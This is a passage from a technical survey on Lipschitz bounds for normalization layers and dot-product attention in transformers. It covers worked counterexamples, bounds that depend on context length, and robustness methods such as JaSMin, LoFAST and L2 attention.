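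Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove a result in the opposite direction for batch normalization, which divides each feature by its size over a batch of examples, whereas RMSNorm divides each token by its own size. Their network has no activation functions, and each layer multiplies the batch, with one row per example, by an orthogonal matrix and then scales every column to length 1. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, but for every depth m there are weights for which the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m.

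Two examples with two features are enough to show the growth. Let the first example be (1, 1) and the second (t, 3.73t) for a tiny t, and let every layer rotate the features by 30 degrees. The rotation turns the first example into (1.366, 0.366). Because the second example is so small, the lengths of the two columns are almost exactly these two numbers. Dividing each column by its length restores the first example to (1, 1) and turns the second into (2t, 7.46t). The second example therefore doubles at every layer, while with t = 0 it would stay at zero. Over 20 layers the difference between these two cases grows by a factor of about a million, as long as it remains small. No column is much shorter than 0.366, so a stabilizer would not prevent the growth.

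The proof by Soleymani and colleagues covers batches of any size k ≥ 2. It starts from two batches that are exponentially close, one with linearly dependent columns and one with almost dependent columns. On average, a random rotation followed by normalization moves the columns of the second batch closer to perpendicular, so at least one rotation does. After m such steps, its columns are far from dependent. Rotating and rescaling columns cannot remove a dependence, so the first batch stays dependent and the two outputs end up a fixed distance apart. The guaranteed rate is modest. For k = 2, with a free parameter of the proof set to 0.9, the Lipschitz constant is at least about 420 after 100 layers. Soleymani and colleagues also extend the theorem to batch normalization with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks.

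In the experiments, specially constructed pairs of inputs moved apart exponentially with depth, but for random nearby pairs, both the median and the 95th percentile of the growth stayed nearly flat. In a test on a trained ResNet56, noise that changed the rank structure of the input image, treated as a matrix, reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. The ResNet56 result supports the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem needs statistics computed from the batch itself, whereas a trained network normally uses stored averages at test time, which makes batch normalization a fixed linear map.

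The theorem does not cover normalizing each token separately, and its conclusion changes in that case. With orthogonal weights and RMSNorm, sensitivity grows exponentially with depth only close to the zero vector. Every layer maps zero to zero, so the slopes there multiply to (1/√ε)ᵐ over m layers. A token whose rms is well above √ε has length close to √d after the first normalization. Orthogonal matrices preserve that length, and each further normalization has a slope of at most about 1, so the sensitivity at such a token does not grow with depth.

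The sensitivity of an RMSNorm network can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the tokens stay far from zero. Suppose d = 2, ε is negligible and every layer has the weight matrix diag(½, 1). The weights map the token (√2, t) to (√2/2, t), which has rms ½ for small t, and normalization then returns (√2, 2t). A small perturbation t therefore doubles at every layer, although the input to each normalization has rms at least ½.

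LayerNorm allows the same growth with orthogonal weights because subtracting the mean can shorten a token. Let u, v and e be perpendicular unit vectors, where all coordinates of e are equal. Let every layer rotate u by 60 degrees toward e and leave v unchanged. Subtracting the mean then removes the token's component along e, so √d·u + tv becomes ½√d·u + tv. Normalization doubles this to √d·u + 2tv.

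These small networks have no residual connections. In a pre-norm transformer, each half of a block computes x + h(N(x)), and its slope is at most 1 + L/ρ(x), where L is the Lipschitz constant of h on normalized inputs. If L = 1 and every token has rms 1, the product of these bounds doubles at every step. If the rms is instead k at step k, the product after m steps is (1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)…(1 + 1/m) = m + 1. Kashyap and colleagues observed that vectors tend to get longer in deeper layers. This would slow the growth of a bound that uses the actual sizes, but not of a global bound, which cannot use them.

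### Bounded outputs and the choice of ε

In return for its steepness near zero, normalization gives the later layers a bound that holds for every input. Humphries and Midgley use the fact that no output coordinate of LayerNorm is more than |gᵢ|√(d − 1) away from its offset. They also bound the next linear map together with the normalization. Let v be one row of that map, multiplied coordinatewise by the gains, and let v̄ be the mean of its entries. Apart from a fixed offset, the result has absolute value at most

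√d·‖v − v̄1‖.

Bounding each coordinate separately gives √(d − 1)·Σᵢ|vᵢ|. For d = 64 and a row with 32 entries of 1 and 32 of −1, the joint bound is 64 and the separate bound is 508.

Normalization provides the bounded factors that products in later layers need, but it shifts the difficulty from very large tokens to very small ones. The measured activations suggest that this tradeoff is good for typical inputs. For a global certificate, normalization replaces an infinite constant with a finite one that contains 1/√ε. Normalizing queries and keys involves the same tradeoff.

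A larger ε reduces the slope without changing the limit on the output. With ε = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm falls to 10. A token with rms 1 still has rms 0.995 after normalization, but a token with rms 0.1 has rms 0.71, so the layer no longer brings small tokens to a common size. The normalization that Pethick uses for SwiGLU corresponds to ε = τ² with a gain of τ, which makes the Lipschitz constant exactly 1 for every τ.

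## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, from p = 1 to p = ∞, if the tokens can be arbitrary vectors. A small change in the tokens can then change the query-key scores by an arbitrarily large amount. Softmax turns these scores into weights between 0 and 1, and attention averages the values with these weights, but the averaging does not bound how quickly the output can change.

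### The proof in one dimension

Let the tokens be n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and let each token be its own value. The product of the query weight and the key weight is a number a ≠ 0. Token i then has the scores a·xᵢxⱼ and the output

fᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, where pᵢ = softmax(a·xᵢx₁, …, a·xᵢxₙ).

Now move only xᵢ. It enters its own output as the query, as one of the keys and as one of the values, and each role contributes one term to the derivative:

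∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Varᵢ + a·xᵢpᵢᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ) + pᵢᵢ.

Here Varᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ² − fᵢ² is the variance of the tokens under the weights of row i, which comes from the covariance form of the softmax Jacobian. When the query moves, score j changes at the rate a·xⱼ, and the average multiplies the resulting weight change by xⱼ again, so the token values enter the derivative twice.

Set xᵢ = 0. Every score in the row is then 0, whatever the other tokens are, and every weight is 1/n. The second term vanishes, which leaves

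∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var(x₁, …, xₙ) + 1/n.

This derivative is the ordinary variance of the n tokens. No entry of a Jacobian can exceed the Jacobian's norm, so a global Lipschitz constant would have to be at least as large as this variance for every choice of tokens. No such constant exists, because the variance has no upper limit.

For the tokens 0, R and −R, the variance is 2R²/3 and the derivative is 2aR²/3 + 1/3, which is 67 when a = 1 and R = 10. With these values, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its weights from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.25, 0.66, 0.09) and its output from 0 to 5.76. For large R, an input change of 1/(aR) moves the output by about 0.58R, so as R grows, a smaller input change causes a larger output change.

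*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* attributes the lack of a global Lipschitz bound to an upper bound that grows with sequence length and input norm. But a growing upper bound does not prove that no global bound exists. The example has only three tokens, so growth in the token norms is enough, even at a fixed sequence length.

The steep region is narrow. If the first token is 1 instead of 0, its derivative is only 0.009, because nearly all the weight is on the token at 10. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves a general version of this. For a fixed number of very large tokens, the local Lipschitz constant is at most C√n, with C independent of the size of the tokens, except on a set of configurations with measure zero. Random inputs will therefore rarely reveal the problem, but a global bound has to cover the exceptions and the inputs near them. When Kim and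 colleagues searched numerically for the input with the largest Jacobian norm, the norm diverged.

### Vectors, masks and biases

For vector tokens, write the score as xⱼᵀAxᵢ with A = W_KᵀW_Q/√d_k. Take the tokens 0, Rv and −Rv for a unit vector v, and move the first one in the direction u. Its output moves at the rate

W_V[(2R²/3)(vᵀAu)v + u/3].

This grows with R² if vᵀAu and W_V v are both nonzero, and such u and v exist whenever A and W_V are nonzero. Kim and colleagues assume only that W_Q and W_K are nonzero, which is slightly too weak because if all queries are perpendicular to all keys, every score is 0 and the head is linear. Two identical heads with opposite output weights also cancel each other. Trained weights are unlikely to fit either exception exactly.

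Masking does not help, because in the order R, −R, 0 the last token still attends to all three.

Adding biases does not make attention globally Lipschitz either. A key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. With a query bias b, a token x has a zero query when W_Q x = −b, and such a token exists if W_Q has full rank, as almost all matrices do. For example, with a query weight of 1 and a bias of 5, the token −5 has a zero query, and its derivative is again a times the variance plus 1/n.

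The proof also works with a nonzero query. Take A = I and the tokens (1, 0), (0, R) and (0, −R). The first token's scores are 1, 0 and 0 for every R, and the derivative of its output's second coordinate with respect to the token's second coordinate is 0.42R² + 0.58, which grows without bound as R increases. The proof only needs one row of the attention matrix to spread its weight over tokens that are far apart.

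### The plain constraint

Attention does satisfy a global quadratic constraint if we compare its output with zero instead of with a second output. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the values and a₁, …, aₙ the outputs. An average is never longer than the longest vector in it, so ‖aᵢ‖² ≤ Σⱼ‖vⱼ‖² for each row. Adding the rows gives

n·Σⱼ‖vⱼ‖² − Σᵢ‖aᵢ‖² ≥ 0.

The norm of the whole output is at most √n times the norm of the values, for all queries and keys. The constant √n cannot be lowered, because all tokens may attend to the same one. For 100 scalar tokens, one equal to 100 and the others to 0.1, with a = 1, the ratio of output norm to value norm is 9.95, close to the limit of 10. The solver can also choose many weights in this constraint, because aᵢᵀTaᵢ ≤ Σⱼ vⱼᵀTvⱼ holds for any matrix T without negative eigenvalues, so each row can have its own T.

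The constraint exists because attention multiplies the values by a matrix from a fixed set. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* writes a nonlinear function as f(x) = Δ(x)x and treats Δ(x) as an uncertain matrix from a known set. In attention, this matrix is the weight matrix P, whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows sum to 1. The difference between two inputs has no such form. If the weights and values are P and V for one input and P′ and V′ for the other, then

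PV − P′V′ = P(V − V′) + (P − P′)V′.

The first term satisfies the √n bound, but the second multiplies the change in the weights by the full values. When the first token in the example moves from 0 to 0.1, the first term contributes 0.02 to the change in that token's output and the second contributes 5.74.

No other incremental quadratic constraint can globally bound the output change w in terms of the input change δ either. To prove such a bound, an LMI needs a matrix M whose block for w is negative definite. In the three-token example, ‖δ‖/‖w‖ goes to zero as R grows. If we divide the constraint by ‖w‖², only the term from the w block remains in the limit. That term is negative, so the constraint fails for large R.

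A large Jacobian norm and a wide output range are easy to confuse. Kim and colleagues fed trained attention layers inputs with one zero token and found that the outputs of dot-product attention covered a much wider range than the inputs. They attribute this to the layer's large Jacobian norm. But each head outputs a weighted average of values, so a steep softmax cannot produce a wide range unless the value or output matrices are also large.

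### Boundedness and agreement between runs

Suppose a loop with three scalar tokens replaces each token at every step with half its attention output, with a = 1. The plain constraint gives ‖x⁺‖ ≤ 0.5√3‖x‖ ≈ 0.87‖x‖, so every run converges to zero, but two runs can move apart before they converge. Runs starting at (0, 10, −10) and (0.1, 10, −10) are 0.1 apart at first, 2.9 apart after one step and 2.5 apart after two. Replacing 10 with a larger R makes the first jump larger without limit, so no single constant can bound the distance between two runs, relative to their initial distance, for all starting points.

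With four or more tokens, 0.5√n is at least 1, so the plain constraint no longer proves convergence. The loop still converges, because the largest absolute value among the tokens at least halves at every step. That argument uses the maximum norm, which is not quadratic.

Between a bound relative to one equilibrium and a bound for every pair of runs, Wang and Manchester (2019), in *Robust Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Differential IQC*, place an intermediate property, which compares all runs with one fixed reference run. Attention has a version of it. For every fixed input Y there is a finite L(Y) such that

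‖f(X) − f(Y)‖ ≤ L(Y)‖X − Y‖ for all X.

The bound with constant L(Y) holds near Y because attention is smooth, and far from Y because its output grows at most in proportion to √n‖X‖. For Y = (0, 10, −10), L(Y) is at least 67, and no single constant works for every Y. The theorem therefore allows a certificate that compares one particular text with all its altered copies, but rules out one that covers all pairs of inputs with the same constant.

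Incremental stability theorems usually assume finite incremental gain, which dot-product attention lacks on unrestricted inputs. In *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024) prove that a feedback loop has exactly one response to each input if the product of its two parts' incremental gains is below 1. Their incremental version of the IQC theorem also requires the nonlinear part to have finite incremental gain, so it can be ruled out for attention on unrestricted inputs without solving an LMI.

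Kim and colleagues observed a practical consequence of the missing Lipschitz bound when they tried to recover X from X + c·f(X), where f is an attention layer. They repeatedly subtracted c·f of the current estimate from the known sum, which is certain to work if c·f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. With dot-product attention, this failed at c = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for inputs with one zero token among 64.

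The plain bound can still help prove an incremental one by giving a region on which the incremental bound holds. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat the layers of a network as continuous time and set each token's velocity equal to its attention output. Tokens within a radius R have speed at most ‖V‖R, where V is the value matrix, so the radius grows by a factor of at most e^(‖V‖T) up to time T. On a ball of radius R, a token's velocity changes with its position at a rate of at most 2‖QᵀK‖‖V‖R², where Q and K are the query and key matrices. If all three matrices are the identity and the tokens start within radius 1, this bound is about 14.8 up to T = 1 and 109 up to T = 2. Geshkovski and colleagues use both bounds to prove that two solutions separate at most exponentially, with a rate that depends on the starting radius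 and on T.

### Bounded inputs and normalization

The theorem holds only if tokens can be arbitrarily large. On a bounded set, the Jacobian of attention is bounded because it is continuous. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) estimates the Lipschitz constant on such sets and extends the result to unbounded inputs only for one type of attention.

*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that cross-attention, which takes its queries from one sequence and its keys and values from another, is Lipschitz on bounded sets for sequences of fixed length. Sensitivity to a query depends on the spread of the keys and values, so bounding them is enough to limit it. Sensitivity to a key also depends on the norm of the query, so limiting it requires bounded queries as well.

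Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, use cross-attention in a controller for quadrotors and prove that any two runs of the transformer stay close if their inputs are close. They call this property global, but their proof requires every entry of the observation sequence to lie between −1/D and 1/D, where D is the number of features. They also use layer normalization and suitably scaled weights to keep the internal state bounded.

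Kim and colleagues considered bounding the inputs of every attention layer with a sigmoid, but warned that gradients vanish where the sigmoid saturates. Normalization already limits the length of the tokens, as Castin and colleagues point out, so the non-Lipschitz theorem does not apply to attention as a function of normalized tokens.

When attention follows a normalization layer, its slope with respect to the unnormalized tokens is also multiplied by the slope of that layer, which is 1/√ε at zero. Castin and colleagues propose to bound the combined map by the Lipschitz constant of attention on the unit sphere, which omits this factor. Their formula for RMSNorm has no ε, and without ε the combined map has no global Lipschitz bound in general.

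Zero queries can also occur after normalization. With d = 4,096 and d_k = 64, W_Q maps many tokens of norm √d to zero. Suppose that one such token attends equally to itself and to two opposite tokens ±√d·v. Suppose also that the three weight matrices have spectral norm 1 and that W_Q and W_K map v to the same unit vector. The calculation for 0, Rv and −Rv still applies, with R² = d, and gives a derivative of about 342.

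In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) still single out attention as the exception among standard layers. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Transformers with a positive ε in every normalization layer have a finite Lipschitz bound, so the difficulty is its size. Kim and colleagues made the same point about bounded inputs, warning that proving that attention is Lipschitz does not help if the constant is very large.

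## Attention bounds on restricted inputs and their growth with context length

If no token is longer than R, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its size depends on R, on the weight matrices, on how the attention weights are distributed and, in some norms, on the number of tokens n. To find where each of these enters, move every token xⱼ by a small δⱼ. To first order, the output of token i changes by

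W_V [ Σⱼ pᵢⱼδⱼ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(δⱼᵀAxᵢ) + CᵢAδᵢ ],

where A = W_KᵀW_Q/√d_k as before, mᵢ is the average token under the attention weights of row i, and Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under those weights. The three terms come from the changed values, the changed keys and the changed query.

The query term is at most S‖δᵢ‖, where S = ‖A‖R², because tokens of norm at most R have variance at most R² in every direction. S is also the largest possible score between two such tokens.

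For the value term, the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths, Σⱼ pᵢⱼ‖δⱼ‖². Adding up the rows gives Σⱼ cⱼ‖δⱼ‖², where cⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ is the total attention that token j receives. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything between 0 and n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same expression for the key term, multiplied by S². If c is the largest column sum, the norm of the Jacobian is therefore at most

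‖W_V‖(√c + S√c + S).

### The √n bound

Since c never exceeds n, the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R grows at most like √n. Castin and colleagues proved this growth with the bound

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(S²(4n + 1) + n),

and Yudin and colleagues later sharpened it to √n‖W_V‖(1 + 2S). Setting c = n in the three-term bound gives √n(1 + S) + S times ‖W_V‖, which is smaller than both. For S = 100 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, that is 1,110 for 100 tokens and about 32,000 for 100,000 tokens.

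The factor √n is real. If every token attends to the same one and W_V is the identity, moving that token by t moves all n outputs by t, which is a total change of √n·t in Euclidean length. Castin and colleagues construct such inputs by placing one token apart from a cluster of n − 1 others. For W_V = I, they prove that the Lipschitz constant on the ball is at least

√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)),

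where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. This is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n ≤ 1 + e^(2γR²). They measured values of γR² on the order of 100 to 1,000 in pretrained GPT-2 and BERT, so the condition holds for any practical context length.

This lower bound does not contain the factor S, but the worst case does. One example has the tokens (0, 3) and (0, −3) and 100 copies of (3, 0), with A = −I and W_V = I, so that S = 9. Each copy has score 0 with the first two tokens and −9 with the other copies, so it divides its attention almost equally between the first two. If those two move in opposite horizontal directions, the outputs change 63 times as much as the inputs. The three-term bound with c = n is 110, the bound of Yudin and colleagues is 192 and that of Castin and colleagues is 316. With ties like this one, the sensitivity grows like S√(n/2). Without ties, the factor R² disappears and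 √n remains, by the theorem on very large tokens in the previous section.

On ordinary text passages of 2 to 100 tokens, Castin and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm of attention layers in BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2 grew roughly like n^(1/4). It grew roughly like √n on inputs that they built to be sensitive. For BERT, the token vectors in these inputs were about as long as those in real text. For the random GPT-2, √n growth required token vectors of length 100, compared with 27.7 for real text. In pretrained GPT-2, the growth could be faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had longer token vectors after LayerNorm. Extrapolated to 100,000 tokens, n^(1/4) would give a factor of 18 and √n a factor of 316, but the measurements stop at 100 tokens.

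### Causal masking

For causal masking, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues prove the bound √3‖W_V‖√(S²(n + 1) + n). It has n + 1 where the unmasked bound has 4n + 1, but the improvement does not depend on masking, because the three-term bound with c = n is never larger and its derivation is the same with and without a mask.

With causal masking, the bound depends on the position of the change. All n tokens can attend to the first one, so the worst case is still √n. Only the last k rows can attend to any of the last k tokens, so if a change affects only those tokens, k replaces c in the bound. For a change to the last 10 tokens of a 100,000-token context, the factor is at most √10 ≈ 3.2 instead of √100,000 ≈ 316.

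Many trained models have attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from most rows. A sink's column can sum to nearly n. If the sink is a fixed marker at the beginning of every text, a causal mask keeps its vector the same whatever text follows, so its column does not matter when comparing two texts.

### Bounds that use the attention weights

Castin and colleagues assume only that the tokens lie in a ball, so their bound has to cover the worst attention pattern. Yudin and colleagues use the weights at the given input. They bound the norm of the Jacobian by

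‖W_V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖·maxᵢ‖Jᵢ‖),

where P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of tokens and Jᵢ is the softmax Jacobian of row i. The norm of P is 1 if every row is uniform and √n if all rows put their whole weight on the same token.

This bound can be tighter or looser than the √n bound. The squared norm ‖X‖² can be as large as nR². With uniform attention, ‖Jᵢ‖ is 1/n, so the factors of n cancel and the bound is at most ‖W_V‖(1 + 2S) for every context length. But a single row that splits its weight equally between two keys raises the maximum to 1/2 and the bound to order n. In the example with 102 tokens, the bound is about 900, compared with 192 for the bound that ignores the attention pattern. On 5,000 ImageNet images in a large vision transformer with 196 tokens, the pattern-based bound was tighter than the earlier ones.

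Yudin and colleagues turned the bound into a training penalty, JaSMin. For each head, it adds to the training loss the logarithm of the largest value over all rows of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), the bound on ‖Jᵢ‖ from the softmax section. Keeping this largest value below 0.09, for example, forces the largest weight in every row to be below 0.1 or above 0.9. A second version, with a parameter k, penalizes the ratio between this value and the corresponding expression for the k-th largest weight, which favors rows that spread their weight evenly over at least k tokens. It does not work with causal masking, because the first rows have fewer than k weights.

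They fine-tuned vision transformers with this penalty and attacked them with small pixel changes. The PGD attack improves the change step by step, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks. Specformer, an earlier method, penalizes the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255 for PGD and 2/255 for AutoAttack.

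| Dataset and method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 91.05 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, Specformer | 90.06 | 12.61 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin | 88.83 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin with k = 10 | 91.08 | 15.47 | 2.45 |
| Imagenette, no penalty | 98.00 | 15.13 | 6.86 |
| Imagenette, Specformer | 98.12 | 15.98 | 7.31 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin with k = 30 | 97.07 | 20.67 | 10.62 |

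JaSMin also lowered the Jacobian norm of the whole network, which Specformer hardly changed. AutoAttack still succeeds on almost all images, and accuracy under attack does not certify robustness. The first version of the penalty also does not bound ‖P‖. Rows with one dominant weight satisfy the penalty, and if that weight is on the same token in every row, ‖P‖ is close to √n.

### Sensitivity around one input

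A local Lipschitz bound covers every pair of inputs in a region, but certifying one image or text only requires comparing that input X with its altered copies X′. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) developed LoFAST, which bounds the change in output for all copies with ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε. They split this change into P(X)(X′ − X) and (P(X′) − P(X))X′, each multiplied by the value and output matrices and summed over the heads.

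The first part is linear in X′ − X, so its maximum is exactly ε times the norm of one large matrix. This matrix includes the residual connection, so the bound accounts for cancellation between the residual connection and the heads. For example, with uniform attention and a value-output matrix of −0.5·I, the exact factor is 1, while adding the norms of the two contributions gives 1.5.

The second part of the bound is the product of a bound on the change in the attention weights and a bound on the size of the values. Both factors depend on the norm of X, so this part dominates when the tokens have large norms. The derivation uses 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax. With the correct value of 1/2, the second part would be half as large.

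Havens and colleagues applied the bound to vision transformers. To keep the bound small, they replaced LayerNorm with a projection that shortens long vectors and leaves short ones unchanged, and they limited the norms of the weight matrices. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that LoFAST and α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier, each certified as correctly classified under all changes up to the given Euclidean length.

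| Network | Method | Length 0.02 | Length 0.05 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 0.055 |
| 3 layers | α,β-CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| 5 layers | LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.094 |
| 5 layers | α,β-CROWN | 44.7 | failed | 20.4 |

The verifier ran out of memory at six layers. In another test at length 0.05, the verifier alone certified 14.35% of the images. Running LoFAST first raised this to 20.03%, because each method certifies some images that the other cannot. LoFAST loses accuracy quickly with depth because its bounds compound from layer to layer. At length 0.1, it certified 3.0% of the images with three layers and none with five.

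### How the norm brings in n

All the bounds so far measure change by the Euclidean length over all tokens, √(Σⱼ‖δⱼ‖²). Suppose again that every token attends to the first one, that W_V = I, and that only the first token moves. Every output then moves exactly as far as that token did. The ratio of output change to input change depends on how we combine the tokens:

| Measure of change | Ratio | n = 100 | n = 100,000 |
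|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the token changes | n | 100 | 100,000 |
| Euclidean length over all tokens | √n | 10 | 316 |
| Largest change to one token | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by n to get averages would not help, because it scales the input and output changes equally.

With the largest token change as the measure, the three terms give a bound without n. The weights in a row sum to 1, so the value term is at most maxⱼ‖δⱼ‖, and the key and query terms are each at most S times that. The Lipschitz bound is

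L = ‖W_V‖(1 + 2S)

for any number of tokens, or 201 for S = 100 and ‖W_V‖ = 1.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses this kind of norm, the largest root-mean-square size of any token. It treats queries, keys and values as three separate inputs and derives the Lipschitz bound max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where each norm is the largest over the tokens. If all three norms are at most 1, attention has Lipschitz bound 1 at every context length. Ataei's range bound for softmax explains why the result does not depend on the number of keys.

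The choice of norm matters most when every token may change a little. If each of n tokens moves by up to 0.001, the Euclidean input change can reach 0.001·√n, and multiplying it by a constant that grows like √n gives an output bound that grows like n. For 100,000 tokens, with S = 1 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, the constant √n(1 + 2S) limits the Euclidean output change to 300, while the largest-token bound limits the change in each output to 0.003.

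### Bounds for any number of tokens

A Euclidean bound can also be independent of n, but it then grows exponentially with S. All scores lie between −S and S, so no attention weight exceeds e^(2S)/n and no column sum exceeds e^(2S). Without a mask, the growth with √n therefore stops once n passes e^(2S), which is about 7 tokens for S = 1, 22,000 for S = 5 and 10⁸⁷ for S = 100. Castin and colleagues state the length-independent bound ‖W_V‖(1 + 3S)e^(2S) and prove that exponential growth in R² is unavoidable, using an example with one token and a cluster of about e^(2γR²) others. With the values of γR² that they measured in trained models, contexts are too short for clusters this large.

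The same constant has been claimed for masked attention, for every p ≥ 1, using a distance that compares tokens position by position and averages the p-th powers of their changes. This constant is too small. If A = 0 and W_V = I, each output is the average of the tokens so far, and the claimed constant is 1. With two tokens, moving the first by 1 moves the outputs by 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 1.5 for p = 1 and 1.12 for p = 2. For p = 1, no constant works for all lengths, because moving the first of n tokens gives a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 12 for 100,000 tokens. For p = 2, Hardy's inequality for running averages limits the ratio to 2 in this example.

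Other length-independent results treat the tokens as a probability distribution and measure change by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must move to turn one collection into the other, regardless of their order. *Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello et al., 2026) includes a proof that attention is Lipschitz in this distance if all tokens lie within radius R. The constant depends on R and the weights but not on the number of tokens. Normalization before every attention layer, with a positive stabilizer ε, keeps the tokens that attention reads within such a radius.

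If tokens can be arbitrarily long, as with a Gaussian distribution, the Lipschitz property fails, but Cole, Nelsen and Furuya (2026) prove a weaker one in *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data*. Their result covers sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails fall off at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. For all such distributions with the same tail bound, inputs at distance t give outputs at distance at most C·t^γ′, with γ′ < 1. The proof cuts off the distribution at a radius R. Inside, the Lipschitz constant grows like e^(k₁R²), and the part outside contributes about e^(−k₂R²). Choosing R to balance the two errors gives a bound with exponent k₂/(k₁ + k₂), up to a logarithmic factor.

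This exponent can be small. If the tail probability beyond R is at most e^(−R²) and ‖A‖ = 1, Cole and colleagues' formulas give k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 1/4, so the exponent is 1/21. Reducing the input distance by a factor of a million then only roughly halves the bound. Cole and colleagues did not try to optimize the exponent. Their transformers have no normalization layers and no causal mask, so the theorem does not cover a standard language model.

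Baptista and colleagues draw N independent tokens from a distribution with unbounded support and compare the attention output with that for the full distribution. The expected error is at most a constant times the sampling error of the input plus N^(−1/2). The bound requires a stricter form of the sub-Gaussian condition, and either tails lighter than Gaussian or sufficiently small weights. For standard Gaussian tokens and p = 1, their sufficient condition on the weights is ‖A‖ < 0.21 in one dimension and roughly ‖A‖ < 0.008 in 64 dimensions.

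Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps*, treat depth as continuous and follow one token through all the layers. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the token's position with n context tokens differs from its position with an infinite context by at most C√(log(1/δ)/n). C does not depend on n or on the dimension, and the bound holds at every depth. They assume smooth weights over depth, bounded token sets and context tokens drawn independently from one distribution. The last assumption fails for ordinary text, whose words are not independent, and for tokens chosen by an adversary. These sampling theorems describe how much the output changes when one typical context replaces another, which a Lipschitz bound on token changes does not address.

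A quadratic constraint lets the solver decide how much n matters. For two inputs whose tokens have length at most R, the change wᵢ in each output satisfies ‖wᵢ‖ ≤ L·maxⱼ‖δⱼ‖. Squaring, replacing the maximum with the sum of squares and adding the rows with weights μᵢ ≥ 0 gives

L²(Σᵢ μᵢ)·Σⱼ‖δⱼ‖² − Σᵢ μᵢ‖wᵢ‖² ≥ 0.

With equal weights, this is the √n‖W_V‖(1 + 2S) bound of Yudin and colleagues. If only the last output matters, as in the final attention layer of a model that predicts the next token, the solver can set all other weights to zero, and the constant is L at every context length. The √n comes from adding up the changes of n outputs. No choice of weights or norm removes the factor S = ‖A‖R², because with the tokens 0, Rv and −Rv from the previous section, moving one token changes its own output at a rate proportional to R².

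## Attention designed for bounded sensitivity

The factor S = ‖A‖R² in the attention bound comes from the query-key product, and the factor √n arises because a column of the attention matrix can sum to as much as n. Several designs change one operation in attention so that one of these factors disappears or has a fixed upper bound.

### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the query-key product with a negative squared distance. In their L2 attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

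exp(−‖W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ‖² / √d_k).

Expanding the square gives −‖qᵢ‖² + 2qᵢᵀkⱼ − ‖kⱼ‖². The term −‖qᵢ‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention plus a penalty on keys with large norms, and it takes about as long to compute.

The penalty guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant if W_Q = W_K. In that case each token has distance zero from itself, and a token at scaled distance z receives at most e^(−z²) times the weight that the token gives itself. Very distant tokens then have almost no influence. For the scaled distances zⱼ = ‖W_Q(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖/d_k^(1/4), Kim and colleagues prove

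Σⱼ pᵢⱼzⱼ² ≤ c, where c·e^(c+1) = n − 1.

The number c grows slightly more slowly than log n. It is 0.46 for 3 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 and 8.4 for 100,000. With the scalar tokens 0, R and −R, the variance that made dot-product attention steep was 2R²/3. In L2 attention with W_Q = 1, this variance is at most 0.46 for any R.

If W_Q and W_K differ, a token can keep its weight however far away it is. For example, with scalar tokens R and 0, W_Q = 1 and W_K = 2, the token at R has query R, and the keys are 2R and 0. Both keys are at distance R from the query, so each gets weight 1/2. Moving the token at 0 then changes the weighted average of the tokens in the other token's row at the rate 1/2 − R², which grows without bound in magnitude as R increases.

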